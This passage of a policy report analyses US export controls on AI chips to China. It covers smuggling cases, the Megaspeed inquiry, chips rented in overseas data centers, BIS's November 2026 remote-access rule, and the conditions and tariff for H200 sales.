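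Other US cases are much smaller. Hao Global's case involved 1,776 H100s, and the plea deal indicates that they reached China. Epoch attributes about 1,600 H100-equivalents to the company ALX Solutions, and 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to a case involving the company Janford Realtor. The quantities defendants have admitted to smuggling are a tiny part of any of the estimates.

Other governments have brought cases under their own laws. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over a scheme to smuggle 74 servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 after raiding 22 locations, as CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* describes. The men allegedly lied to suppliers about who would use servers that CNAS values at $390 million. To convict them, prosecutors would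 have to prove that they lied, but not that the chips reached China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began as a spinoff of the Chinese game company 7Road. It buys Nvidia hardware, installs it in data centers in Southeast Asia, and rents much of the capacity to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. According to International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a customer within four days in 2023, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in the region. US investigators suspect that the company also sent chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and prosecutors have not charged it.

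Several large figures for its business are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Figure | Who reported it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion, at least 136,000 chips | Bloomberg | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported from 2023 to November 2025 |
| At least $4.8 billion | The New York Times | AI equipment that a Malaysian sister company bought from June 2024 to February 2026 |
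| At least $7.5 billion, about 240,000 chips | The Information | Nvidia chips that companies in China linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, imported from 2023 |

Bloomberg and the Times both used trade records, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* and *חשד לריגול*, an account of the Times investigation in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Bloomberg's and the Times' figures overlap, and both include purchases for Southeast Asia. Megaspeed could generally receive the hardware there legally at the time, so a large purchase for the region is not evidence of smuggling.

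The Information's $7.5 billion figure is a much more serious allegation because it concerns chips inside China. NDTV Profit's *Alice Huang Network's Nvidia Chip Imports May Be Just The Tip* reports the figure from an interview with The Information's Asia bureau chief. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* explains that the network centered on a Shanghai data center operator, Shanghai Century Litong, which also bought chips from sources other than Megaspeed, so the figure doesn't measure what Megaspeed itself diverted. If the figure is correct, though, this one network obtained more chips than all the cases on Epoch's list combined.

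The main evidence against Megaspeed itself is that about 50,000 of its chips are unaccounted for. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that his company had counted every chip deployed at Megaspeed, according to Observer (2026). His statement is compatible with the gap, since a count of deployed chips does not include chips that Megaspeed never installed, whether they were in storage, in transit or in China. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the unaccounted-for chips went to China.

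The evidence that restricted chips reached people connected to Megaspeed is firmer. Bloomberg found details of servers in the filings of Chinese firms that had pledged them as collateral for loans. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that one filing contained the serial number of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center with ties to Huang. Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* reports that another firm, which she had founded and left in 2017, listed 22 Dell servers that Aperia, a different Singapore cloud company, had originally bought. Bloomberg does not know how the Blackwell rack got to Shanghai and found no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site.

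#### The stalled inquiry

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* cites a New York Times report that an official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia that year and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

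What happened next is in dispute. Globes' *הקשר בין הואנג למרגלת הסינית*, which also draws on the Times, reports that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had approved the contact. BIS turned down Nvidia's request to meet one of the investigators, and some investigators worried that the involvement of such a senior official would compromise the case. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to stop its work and took over the case.

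The sequence looks bad but does not prove that Nvidia stopped the inquiry. A regulator can have good reason to step aside for a criminal investigation, and Globes notes it is unclear whether the email led to the decision. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and Nvidia says it regularly contacts the authorities to answer questions and help prevent smuggling.

During the delay, from October 2025 to February 2026, more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, according to shipping records that the Times reviewed. Most of it was listed as containing Blackwell chips. Had Megaspeed been on the Entity List, these shipments would have required a license. Nvidia had already blocked Megaspeed by then and has not explained how the shipments continued. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department had wanted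 Megaspeed on the list for months.

#### What officials have found

In February 2025, Singapore's police opened their own investigation into whether servers that companies had declared for Malaysia had gone somewhere else. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports the results, which the Ministry of Home Affairs released on November 12. The police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offenses relating to the declarations, but concluded that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They warned her for this and barred her from returning. They had not investigated her for espionage. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people remains open.

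In December 2025 Megaspeed said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its operations over the previous six months and found no evidence of illegal activity, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026). None of the three has published results that would settle the matter, and the Malaysian ministry has since said it has not cleared the company.

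BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS can make this judgment without showing that diversion took place. One of the seven is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips.

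Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that listing Megaspeed would do almost nothing, because BIS had left out the "Footnote 4" designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made products, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips already applies in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware is probably right about the most powerful chips, but weaker chips that this rule does not cover could still reach Megaspeed.

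The listing came at the end of a month of scandal at Nvidia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scandal led members of both parties to push harder to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. It also led Nvidia to announce that it would require some foreign cloud providers to verify where their chips are.

### Renting chips abroad

Epoch's estimate leaves out rented chips, and most of the evidence on them comes from individual deals. The best-documented large deal is between Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and Datasection, a Japanese marketing technology company that moved into AI data centers. The Financial Times reported the details, and ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* recounts them in Russian.

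Datasection has contracts worth more than $1 billion with a customer that sources identified as Tencent. Most of its first 15,000 Blackwell chips are reserved for that customer for three years. These chips are 5,000 B200s near Osaka, which cost $272 million, and 10,000 newer B300s ordered for Sydney. If each chip has at least the total processing performance (TPP) of a B200, the 15,000 are equivalent to 34,000 H100s or more. Datasection says the Commerce Department and Nvidia approved its use of the chips, and it can cancel the contracts if US rules change.

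A smaller deal followed the same pattern in Indonesia. The telecommunications company Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks containing 2,300 Blackwell chips, after signing up the Shanghai startup INF Tech as the customer. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes the servers as having gone to China. That is probably a misreading, because the lawyers the Journal consulted considered the deal legal, and shipping Blackwell chips to China without a license would have been illegal. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license for this purchase, which was about three times the rule's annual license-free allowance.

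Some of China's largest AI developers rely on such arrangements. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained models in Southeast Asian data centers owned by non-Chinese companies. According to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*, training abroad increased steadily after the United States restricted the H20 chip in April 2025. The restriction seems to have shifted part of the demand to rented data centers, where Chinese companies could use much better chips.

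A company that rents chips is in a weaker position than one that owns them, because it can lose access when a contract ends or a rule changes, and the provider may be able to see how heavily it uses the chips. But it gets the latest hardware without the risks of smuggling, and the seller can support and repair the chips, which Nvidia says it refuses to do for smuggled ones. For a company that needs thousands of chips in one place, renting has probably been the better option.

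### Who checks

BIS can send an officer to check whether a chip is where the buyer said it would be, but it has few people for this work. In 2023, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. At eight chips to a server, Megaspeed's 136,000 chips alone would fill 17,000 servers. An officer can check a sample during a visit, but the owner can move the servers afterward.

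When CNAS published its study in June 2025, BIS had an annual budget of $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House had asked Congress to raise the total budget to $313 million for 2026. CNAS supported the increase and argued that fines would probably pay for it.

More money would not have solved everything in the Megaspeed case. BIS inspected the company in 2024 and again in June 2025, but did not add it to the Entity List until 17 months after the second inspection. Tehran Times' *Jensen Huang's exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained* cites a New York Times report that Commerce had added no companies to the list for more than a year, its longest pause in 18 years.

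BIS has so few officers that it depends on sellers to vet their customers. The Times found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. BIS also depends on the governments of the countries that chips pass through, which have their own laws and interests.

Malaysia's position has been unclear. On November 10, 2026, the trade minister said his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix because it had seen no evidence of a crime. The home minister then said police had been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit point, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. He would not say what the police had found or whether Speedmatrix was a target.

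In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 AI servers worth about $12 million that were bound for another Asian country. After BIS listed Megaspeed, the Malaysian government said it would tell data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

Singapore prosecutes companies that lie to get around other countries' unilateral export controls, though it does not enforce the controls themselves. It charged four people and companies with fraud and related offenses between February 2025 and July 2026. The servers in its investigation came from American suppliers and went on to Malaysia, so the police needed records from the United States and Malaysia. The police say that Super Micro gave them only limited cooperation, and that the US Justice Department and the FBI have provided little help despite repeated requests since September 2025.

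## What do the US rules cover now, and what do they leave out?

BIS's rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, four days before BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. It requires suppliers to get a license to send AI chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies large amounts of computing power, and for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make AI chips to their designs, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

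The rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The interim final rule binds companies immediately, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and can still change it.

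### Renting more than 12 million TPP

The most important part is a new end-use control in section 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, companies from Macau and the D:5 countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". A company counts as being from these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The control covers all AI chips in entries 3A090.a and 3A090.b and the servers that contain them.

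Aggregate TPP is simply the TPP of all the chips in a group added together, so the threshold is easy to convert:

- For the H100, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips exceed it.
- For the B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = 222.2, so 223 chips exceed it.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the TPP of the B300. Nvidia also sells these chips in racks of 72. Three racks come to about 11.7 million TPP, and a fourth puts the customer over the limit.

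This threshold is low, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a license. With cooling, 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The large rental deals that journalists have uncovered are far over the limit. If Indosat's 2,300 Blackwell chips are B200s, they total about 83 million TPP, and Datasection's 5,000 B200s near Osaka total 180 million.

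The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use, regardless of the size of the data center or the shipment. A data center with 50,000 H100s stays under the threshold if its Chinese customers have access to only 700 of them. But once a data center is over the threshold, the text appears to require a license for any further chip it receives, even one meant for a German customer.

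An operator cannot avoid the control by splitting a customer's chips between sites, because BIS counts access across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. The law firm adds that the rule leaves unclear whether an operator must add up the chips that separate Chinese customers use. If it must, two customers with 400 H100s each would put it over the limit. The rule's text uses the plural "companies", so a cautious operator will count all these customers' chips together.

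The control also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS intends it to apply when a data center's customer is not from a D:5 country but trains or helps train AI models for a company that is, or provides models to such a company. The last condition is very broad and, read literally, could cover a Singapore company that rents 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot and sells access to a Chinese business.

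### What suppliers and operators must do

BIS expects a supplier to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, and to be able to show BIS the results. The checks must cover whether anyone from Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the export control through restructurings or spinoffs, as the National Law Review notes.

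If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt, apply for a license or give up the sale. An honest data center with poor records may therefore be unable to buy chips.

A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient that the operator will need its own license before it exceeds the 12 million limit, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS can also notify a particular company that its shipments need a license.

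If an operator switches to renting above the limit after delivery, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)". The operator then needs a license, even if the chips stay in the same racks and it had no part in importing them. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but a company that knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on this exemption.

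BIS reviews applications under the data center control case by case. Legal 500 takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licenses, but BIS has not explained what it will consider. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that direct sales to Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial, apart from some weaker chips. So a Chinese company with almost no chance of buying 1,000 B300s may get permission to rent them. This difference is defensible because the US government can cut off rented chips much more easily than chips a company owns.

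#### The exception for recommender systems

An operator does not need this license if it provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content based on things like users' past behavior. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. An operator that uses the exception must report the company's name, the aggregate TPP and its checks on the customer.

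The exception could help online shops and social media companies, but it excludes any system that generates text, images, video or software, or includes a model that does. ByteDance could use the exception for a cluster that chooses videos for TikTok, but not if the same cluster also trained a chatbot. Katten also found an inconsistency between the rule, which exempts recommender systems, and its preamble, which suggests that operators serving them may continue for only 90 days without a license.

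### Operators that already have Chinese customers

The rule has no permanent exemption for existing contracts. A data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries must have a license, not just a pending application, by February 17, 2027 to continue. An operator that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions", which presumably means it will have trouble getting more chips.

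BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though it probably means more than 12 million TPP. It also did not explain what happens if an operator applies in December and BIS has not decided by February. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that BIS did not identify which prohibition the license would lift. An operator that keeps serving an existing customer has not exported anything or changed how it uses its chips.

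BIS also announced that some of these deals had needed a license all along. Since 2023, the headquarters provision has covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" from Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says this includes chips that such a company bought directly or indirectly, and chips in a data center where it remotely uses more than 50 percent of the computing power. It told companies that had violated the requirement to report themselves.

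The National Law Review describes this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS advised in 2009 that cloud services fall outside the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The 50 percent test does not strictly contradict that advice, because the advice concerned the cloud service and the test concerns the shipment of chips, but an exporter could hardly have inferred the test from the word "for".

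The test has no minimum size. If a Chinese company uses 60 of a data center's 100 H100s, then under BIS's reading the supplier needed a license, even though 60 H100s have less than 1 million TPP. The reading could also affect Datasection's reported deal with Tencent, although Datasection says it had the Commerce Department's approval.

### Five more countries

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on the destination, not on who will use the chips. A supplier normally needs a license even to send AI chips to a Malaysian bank with no Chinese customers, or to move them between Malaysian companies. According to Legal 500, about 45 destinations now have such a requirement. The United Arab Emirates is one of them, but on more favorable terms.

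BIS chose the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. According to the National Law Review, the four Southeast Asian countries had regularly ranked among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, much higher than the size of their economies would suggest. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to lower their status under US export controls.

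Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. An American cloud company can therefore keep sending chips to its own data centers in Malaysia, but the exporter must report these shipments to BIS every month. The reports list the companies involved and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The first report is due on December 1, 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Shipments that were already on their way to the five countries on November 19 need no license if they arrive by December 21.

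The exemption gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage over local competitors, which must wait for BIS to approve each purchase. The exemption doesn't apply to the data center control, so even an American company needs a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer from its Malaysian data center.

### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

The rule tightens BIS's January 2025 presumption for chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. Chip factories and packaging companies lose some of the ways to show that a chip is not a controlled data center chip, including some attestations about the finished chip, when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country from groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five new countries. The designer then generally needs BIS approval or "authorized" status. This could affect a small company in Malaysia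 that designs phone processors, although its chips have little to do with AI.

BIS also added a worldwide license requirement for chips that fall under 3A090.a if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption in Israel. Designers can qualify as authorized only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that cooperate closely with the United States on export controls, and Israel is in neither group. Unless BIS individually approves an Israeli designer, the factory therefore needs a license to ship that designer's advanced AI chips, even to Germany.

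### A Malaysian operator with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 5,000 B300s from a server maker in Taiwan for a data center in Johor. The data center's first customers are Malaysian and Japanese companies with no ties to China.

The server maker needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer isn't American. It also has to ask how the operator checks its customers. If the operator already plans to rent chips to a Chinese company above the limit, the server maker must seek approval for that use as well. Once the chips have arrived, the operator can rent them to its Malaysian and Japanese customers without another license, as long as those customers aren't training or providing models for Chinese companies.

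A year later, a Chinese company asks to rent 1,000 of the chips. Their aggregate TPP is 54 million (1,000 × 54,000), four and a half times the threshold. The operator must get a license under the data center control before it gives the customer access. The Malaysia requirement also covers transfers within the country, so the application should probably ask for approval under both requirements. The 50 percent test doesn't apply, because the customer would use only a fifth of the data center's computing power.

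The operator could instead offer the Chinese company 222 chips, which is just under the threshold. If it had bought H100s, 1,000 of them would have come to 15.8 million TPP, and it would still have needed the license. The outcome depends more on the operator's nationality and location:

| Operator | License to receive 5,000 B300s? | License to rent 1,000 to a Chinese company? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
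| American company in Malaysia | No, but the exporter files monthly reports | Yes |
| German company in Germany | No, but the supplier must warn the operator about the limit | Yes |
| American company in Virginia | No | No |

A data center operator in Virginia could rent 10,000 B300s to a Chinese company without a license, because the new rule covers only foreign data centers. BIS could not easily have covered such rentals with export controls on hardware, since the chips never leave the United States.

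### The objections from industry

Most published objections so far come from law firms that advise chip suppliers, cloud companies and lenders. These firms also sell help with compliance, but many of the problems they identified are plain from the text.

One open question is how to measure what a customer uses. Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, not the total amount of computing. As BIS defines the threshold, a Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for one night appears to exceed it, while one that rents 700 all year does not, although the second does several hundred times as much computing. Cloud customers also often change how many chips they use from hour to hour. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators will need a reliable way to track aggregate TPP across all their customers.

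They will also need information that their contracts may not entitle them to. A supplier has to ask the data center about its customers, and the data center may have to ask those customers who uses their models. If a customer refuses, the data center may have to choose between losing the customer and losing access to new chips. Dechert warns lenders that licensing problems can delay a data center, cut its revenue and reduce the value of the chips that secure a loan.

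Companies may find it hard to get answers from BIS. A week before the rule came out, Powers (2026) argued in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry.

The only early estimate of the rule's cost comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The total includes delays, which may last only until BIS grants a license, and some business that BIS wanted to stop.

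### What remains outside the rules

Chinese companies can still rent chips below the threshold if they use no more than half of a data center's computing power. At 40 percent of peak speed, 757 H100s perform about 10^25 operations in a year, a tenth of the 10^26-operation threshold for the largest models. That is too slow to train a leading model but enough to train a good one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which 757 H100s could provide in about five months.

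A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one model on all of them, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. But it could easily use them to run finished models, since each copy of a model works independently. The rule therefore restricts large-scale training more effectively than it restricts running models. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train at home and run their models abroad.

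The rules also do not automatically cover companies that belong to a listed company but are not on the Entity List themselves. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to cover affiliates of some listed companies, then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Until then, Megaspeed's listing does not automatically cover affiliates that BIS did not list. The headquarters provision may not cover them either, because Megaspeed is based in Singapore.

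Outside the roughly 45 listed destinations, companies can still build clusters of any size if they have no ties to a D:5 country and do not rent too much computing power to companies with such ties. An Indian company, for example, can import 100,000 B300s without a license. BIS has now formally deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's caps and country groups because it chose to concentrate on China. But if a large cluster in a friendly country became a security problem for some other reason, BIS would have no license to revoke.

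The repeal also removed entry 4E091, the control on model weights. BIS had never enforced it, so little changed in practice. An American developer may need a license to run a model for a Chinese company on 1,000 H100s in Ireland, because the preamble treats this as indirect access. But no control specifically on AI models would stop the developer from sending the company the weights instead, although broader controls on military and weapons uses could still apply.

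BIS also deleted the special status for validated data centers, along with its security requirements. The new checks focus on who uses the computing power and do little to protect the chips from theft or to stop hackers from copying the models stored in the same data centers. BIS can attach security conditions to licenses for Malaysia or Brazil, but a data center in India or Poland can usually import its chips without meeting any US security standard.

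## On what terms may AI chips be sold to China?

A US company can apply to sell AI chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to customers in China, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The company must meet limits on performance and quantity and have a US laboratory test the chips. A 25 percent tariff applies to the H200 and its closest AMD equivalent. More powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, still face a presumption of denial. By May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips on these terms, but few seem to have reached mainland China, largely because Beijing restricted imports.

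### The H20 and the 15 percent share

In April 2025, the US government imposed a license requirement on Nvidia's H20 and on the MI308, a comparable chip from its American competitor AMD. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), officials told Nvidia that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Sales stopped until July, when Nvidia announced that officials had promised it licenses. Wccftech reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, objected, saying the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

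In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. AMD accepted the same terms. Some former officials objected that Washington had previously refused to bargain with Beijing over national security decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

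The deal brought in very little money. Chinese regulators questioned Tencent and ByteDance about their H20 purchases and raised information security concerns. In September, the Financial Times reported that Beijing had told the largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel their orders, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*. Customs officers then began checking shipments at major ports. Nvidia sold only $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to *地緣政治重創中國業務 輝達直言：很失望*, from the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. Fifteen percent of that is $7.5 million.

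### The conditions for the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than both. The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented the decision on January 15, 2026, with a rule that sets several conditions for case-by-case review.

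**Performance.** The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit just under these limits, as it did with the H20.

**Volume.** The total TPP of a product that goes to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total that US customers have received for use in the United States since the product's launch. If US customers have received 1.6 million H200s, for example, up to 800,000 can go to China.

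Estimates of what this limit allows differ by a factor of two. Saif Khan, a White House technology official under President Biden, told Reuters that it would allow about two million chips, as much computing power as a typical leading US AI company owned at the time (Reuters' *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* (2026)). The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the limit between 787,000 and one million H200s, based on past sales. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from another think tank, IAPS, estimates about 890,000. The lower figures are more convincing. Two million would require US sales of four million, but IAPS estimates that US customers bought a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs, AMD's closest equivalent.

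**US supply.** The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US customers. BIS did not explain how to test this. The Institute for Progress found little public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s would hurt US buyers, who had mostly moved on to newer chips. It found strong evidence that making more H200s would, because they need the same scarce memory and packaging as Nvidia's better chips. It estimated that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times as much TPP. By early March 2026, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China. If the institute is right, BIS should have refused to license them.

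Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must test the chips to confirm their specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch. The tests should reveal whether the chips are faster than the exporter declared, but not where they go after shipment.

**Customers and remote users.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must list the intended users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran, which for a Chinese cloud company could mean most of its customers. Buyers that rent out chips also may not give the weights of models trained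 on those chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

The customer conditions are the hardest to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that they will depend on audits inside China, where the United States has little leverage. BIS can't easily find out who is using a server in Shanghai, and a Chinese company has little reason to report a customer connected to the armed forces.

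The rule covers only chips that go from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license for an H200 sent directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, and for one sent to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia.

### How the tariff collects 25 percent

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips into the United States before it can export them to China under BIS's rule. On January 14, 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain AI chips. The government gets its share through this tariff when the chips arrive for testing. The rule itself does not mention a payment.

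As Pillsbury (2026) explains, the tariff covers two narrow ranges of performance. One has a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The other has a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. Applying these ranges and the export ceiling to the manufacturers' specifications gives this result:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review for China? | Tariff? |
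|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No | No |

The ranges fit the H200 and the MI325X so closely that the government must have chosen them to match those two chips. An H100 could apparently go to China under the same rule without the tariff.

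Importers don't pay the tariff on chips for US data centers, research, startups, repairs, government agencies and most other domestic uses. Mondaq (2026) notes that the tariff isn't limited to chips bound for China, but in practice it falls mainly on chips that will leave the country again. Importers can often get a duty refunded when they reexport the goods, which is known as drawback, but Trump's order forbids this for the chip tariff. Pillsbury suggests that an importer might still avoid the tariff with a temporary import bond, which allows goods to enter duty-free for testing.

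Chinese companies had ordered H200s at about $27,000 each, according to Reuters. If US customs used that value, the tariff would be $6,750 per chip.

### Is it legal to charge for a license?

The Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on goods "exported from any State". The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress may want to assess whether the government has the authority to take a share of licensed chip sales.

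The 15 percent share is difficult to reconcile with the ban on fees. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it because they needed licenses, which undercuts the possible defense that their agreement made the money neither a fee nor a tax. The amount also wasn't tied to what it cost BIS to review an application. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports partly because it depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services the exporter used. The constitutional argument is weaker for H20s that went directly from Asia to China, because they were never exported from a US state.

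The tariff is easier to defend in court because it is a duty on imports, which the Constitution allows. Trump imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. A challenger could argue that it is really an export tax, since it exempts almost every chip that stays in the country. A chip that enters only for a laboratory test also seems unlikely to threaten national security. The government could answer that importers owe the duty on entry, whichever foreign country the chip goes to next.

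The companies that pay are the most obvious challengers, but they have little reason to sue. They need licenses from the same government, which might stop granting licenses if they won.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published license records for December 2025 to May 2026. BIS normally keeps such records confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 percent.

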